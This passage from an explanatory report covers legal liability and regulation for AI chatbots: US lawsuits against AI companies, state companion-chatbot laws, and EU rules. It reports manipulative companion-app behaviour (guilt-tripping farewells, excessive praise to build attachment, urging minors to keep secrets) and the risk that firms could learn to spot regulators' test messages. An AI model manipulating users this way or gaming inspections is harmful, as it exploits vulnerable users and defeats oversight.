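Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company can't defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Nelson's parents cite this law, but it still lets OpenAI dispute causation and argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

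### Whom plaintiffs sue

Plaintiffs mainly sue companies, because companies control the products and can pay. They often name several companies in the same group. West Virginia, for example, sued eight OpenAI entities. Plaintiffs have also sued suppliers. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the estate of Soelberg's mother sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

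The claims against Google in *Garcia* matter to anyone who supplies a model or computing power. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. She noted that the app's use of technology Google had made public wouldn't have been enough to make Google liable. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the alleged wrongdoing, based partly on its employees' research into how people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. An internal warning can therefore count against a company that proceeds anyway, which creates a problem for firms that want their engineers to write their concerns down.

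When plaintiffs have sued individuals, they have mostly named chief executives and founders. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the model. They moved to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway denied the motion so that Garcia could gather evidence, and invited them to refile it after 90 days. The theory for keeping them in the case depended on whether they had dominated the company and misused its corporate form, not on whether they had written code.

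The Raine complaint lists unnamed OpenAI employees as defendants. US plaintiffs use such placeholders so they can add names later, once the company's documents show who did what.

No reported ruling in these cases has held an individual engineer liable, though it is legally possible. In US law, an employee who personally commits a wrong can generally be liable for it along with the employer, and an engineer who knowingly hid a test result would be in a weaker position than one who reported it. But strict liability usually falls on the businesses that make and sell a product, and California requires employers to cover most losses that workers incur in doing their jobs. Tom could be morally to blame for staying silent even if he never appears in court.

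### State laws on companion chatbots

Some US states now specify parts of the interface in advance. Their laws mostly cover "companion" chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. California's SB 243 exempts a bot used only for customer service. The pharmacy's plain "Health assistant" would probably be exempt, but Rosa, which has a memory and expresses worry about the customer, might not be.

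| | California, SB 243 | New York | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| First notice that it is AI | If users might think it human, and for known minors | Everyone | If users might think it human, and for minors | Everyone |
| Repeated notice | Minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Everyone, every three hours | Minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Everyone every three hours, minors every hour |
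| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol with crisis referrals | A protocol to detect risk and refer users | A published protocol with crisis referrals | A published protocol and counts of referrals |
| Engagement techniques | No general ban | No general ban | Bans some for minors | Bans a longer list for minors |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users | The attorney general | Injured users | Injured users and the attorney general |

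The three-hour interval appears in all four laws, but there is little evidence for that number, and short, frequent chats can escape it.

California and Oregon let injured users claim $1,000 for each violation, or their actual losses if those are higher. Because the sum is fixed, a user could sue over a missing reminder without calculating their losses. In New York, a user whose chatbot leaves out the notice must rely on the attorney general to act, and the state can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

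The largest difference is in the rules on engagement techniques. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which work rather like a slot machine, but legislators removed the restriction before passing the bill. Oregon bans such rewards for minors, along with messages that simulate distress when a young user tries to leave.

Washington's ban covers more of what companion apps do. With minors, apps may not prompt the user to come back for companionship, praise them excessively to create attachment, engage in romantic role-play, respond to a goodbye with guilt or loneliness, encourage them to keep secrets from their parents, or present purchases as necessary for the relationship. Five of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited replied to farewells in ways that might break the goodbye rule if the user were a minor.

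The ban doesn't protect adults, and most of the people whose deaths are described in the motion for coordination in San Francisco were adults. It is also vaguer than a rule requiring timed notices. A judge can easily determine whether a notice appeared on time, but will have trouble deciding when praise becomes excessive and whether anyone intended it to create attachment.

### The European Union's rules

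Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI by their first interaction. Providers don't have to tell people when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and they don't have to repeat the notice. Other parts of the article cover labels for deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content. The 2026 amendments gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

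Article 14 comes much closer to prescribing an interface. Providers must design high-risk systems with suitable tools for people to oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This addresses the problem of people clicking through approval prompts, though the article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

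Most chatbots and coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and may apply to an older app if a later update changes it substantially. The directive counts software as a product, including software provided online, which settles for the EU part of the argument in the US courts. Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a plaintiff wouldn't need the physical injury that New York law requires.

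A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its design, labelling and instructions, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. This presumption would help claimants most when the model is opaque. The fold in the pharmacy app is easy to understand, so the customer might have to prove her case without it.

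The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, draw a boundary like the one in *Garcia*. Information isn't a product, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for the contents of an e-book. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as information or as a software malfunction, but a claim about the fold doesn't raise that question.

The directive places liability on manufacturers, component makers, importers and certain other businesses. The directive creates no claim against the employee who designed the screen.

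### What a required notice can secure

A notice ensures that information appears on the screen. This can help people who don't know they are talking to software, perhaps because they are young, confused, or listening to a realistic voice on the phone. It also lets regulators prove a breach from a screenshot. But a notice can't make anyone read it or act on it, and nearly everyone in the label experiment already knew they were talking to an AI.

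Critics of such laws argue that they reward companies for displaying the right elements on screen. For example, one hypothetical companion app might show minors every required reminder, then have its character plead with them to stay. Another might have no reminders, but its characters say goodbye politely and never message users asking them to return. The first app would comply with New York's law and the second wouldn't, though the second is probably better for its users. Washington's ban on using guilt to keep users from leaving would also apply to the first app, but only for minors.

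A warning that people have learned to ignore might also help a company in court. In *Garcia*, Conway explained that under Florida law a plaintiff who didn't read a product's warning label generally can't win a claim for failure to warn. The company wouldn't get the same benefit against a claim for defective design. The European directive's recitals state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

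In the US, complying with a statute usually doesn't defeat a negligence claim, although a jury may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Violating the statute can count heavily against the company. Companies therefore have a strong reason to comply with the statute but a weaker one to look for problems it doesn't cover.

There is still a good case for simple rules, because a small company can follow them without hiring researchers and a regulator can check them without access to private conversations. A stronger-sounding duty, such as one to "avoid emotional dependence", might be unenforceable while trials give conflicting results about which features cause dependence.

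A law could require some features to produce results that inspectors can test, and Washington's rule on goodbyes is a good candidate. A regulator could open test accounts for minors, send 300 varied farewells, and read the replies. If none were manipulative, it could be 95% confident that the true rate of manipulative replies to similar farewells was below about 1%. For crisis referrals, it could send messages written by clinicians and publish how many the app missed. Companies might learn to recognise the test messages, so inspectors would have to keep changing them and include some long conversations.
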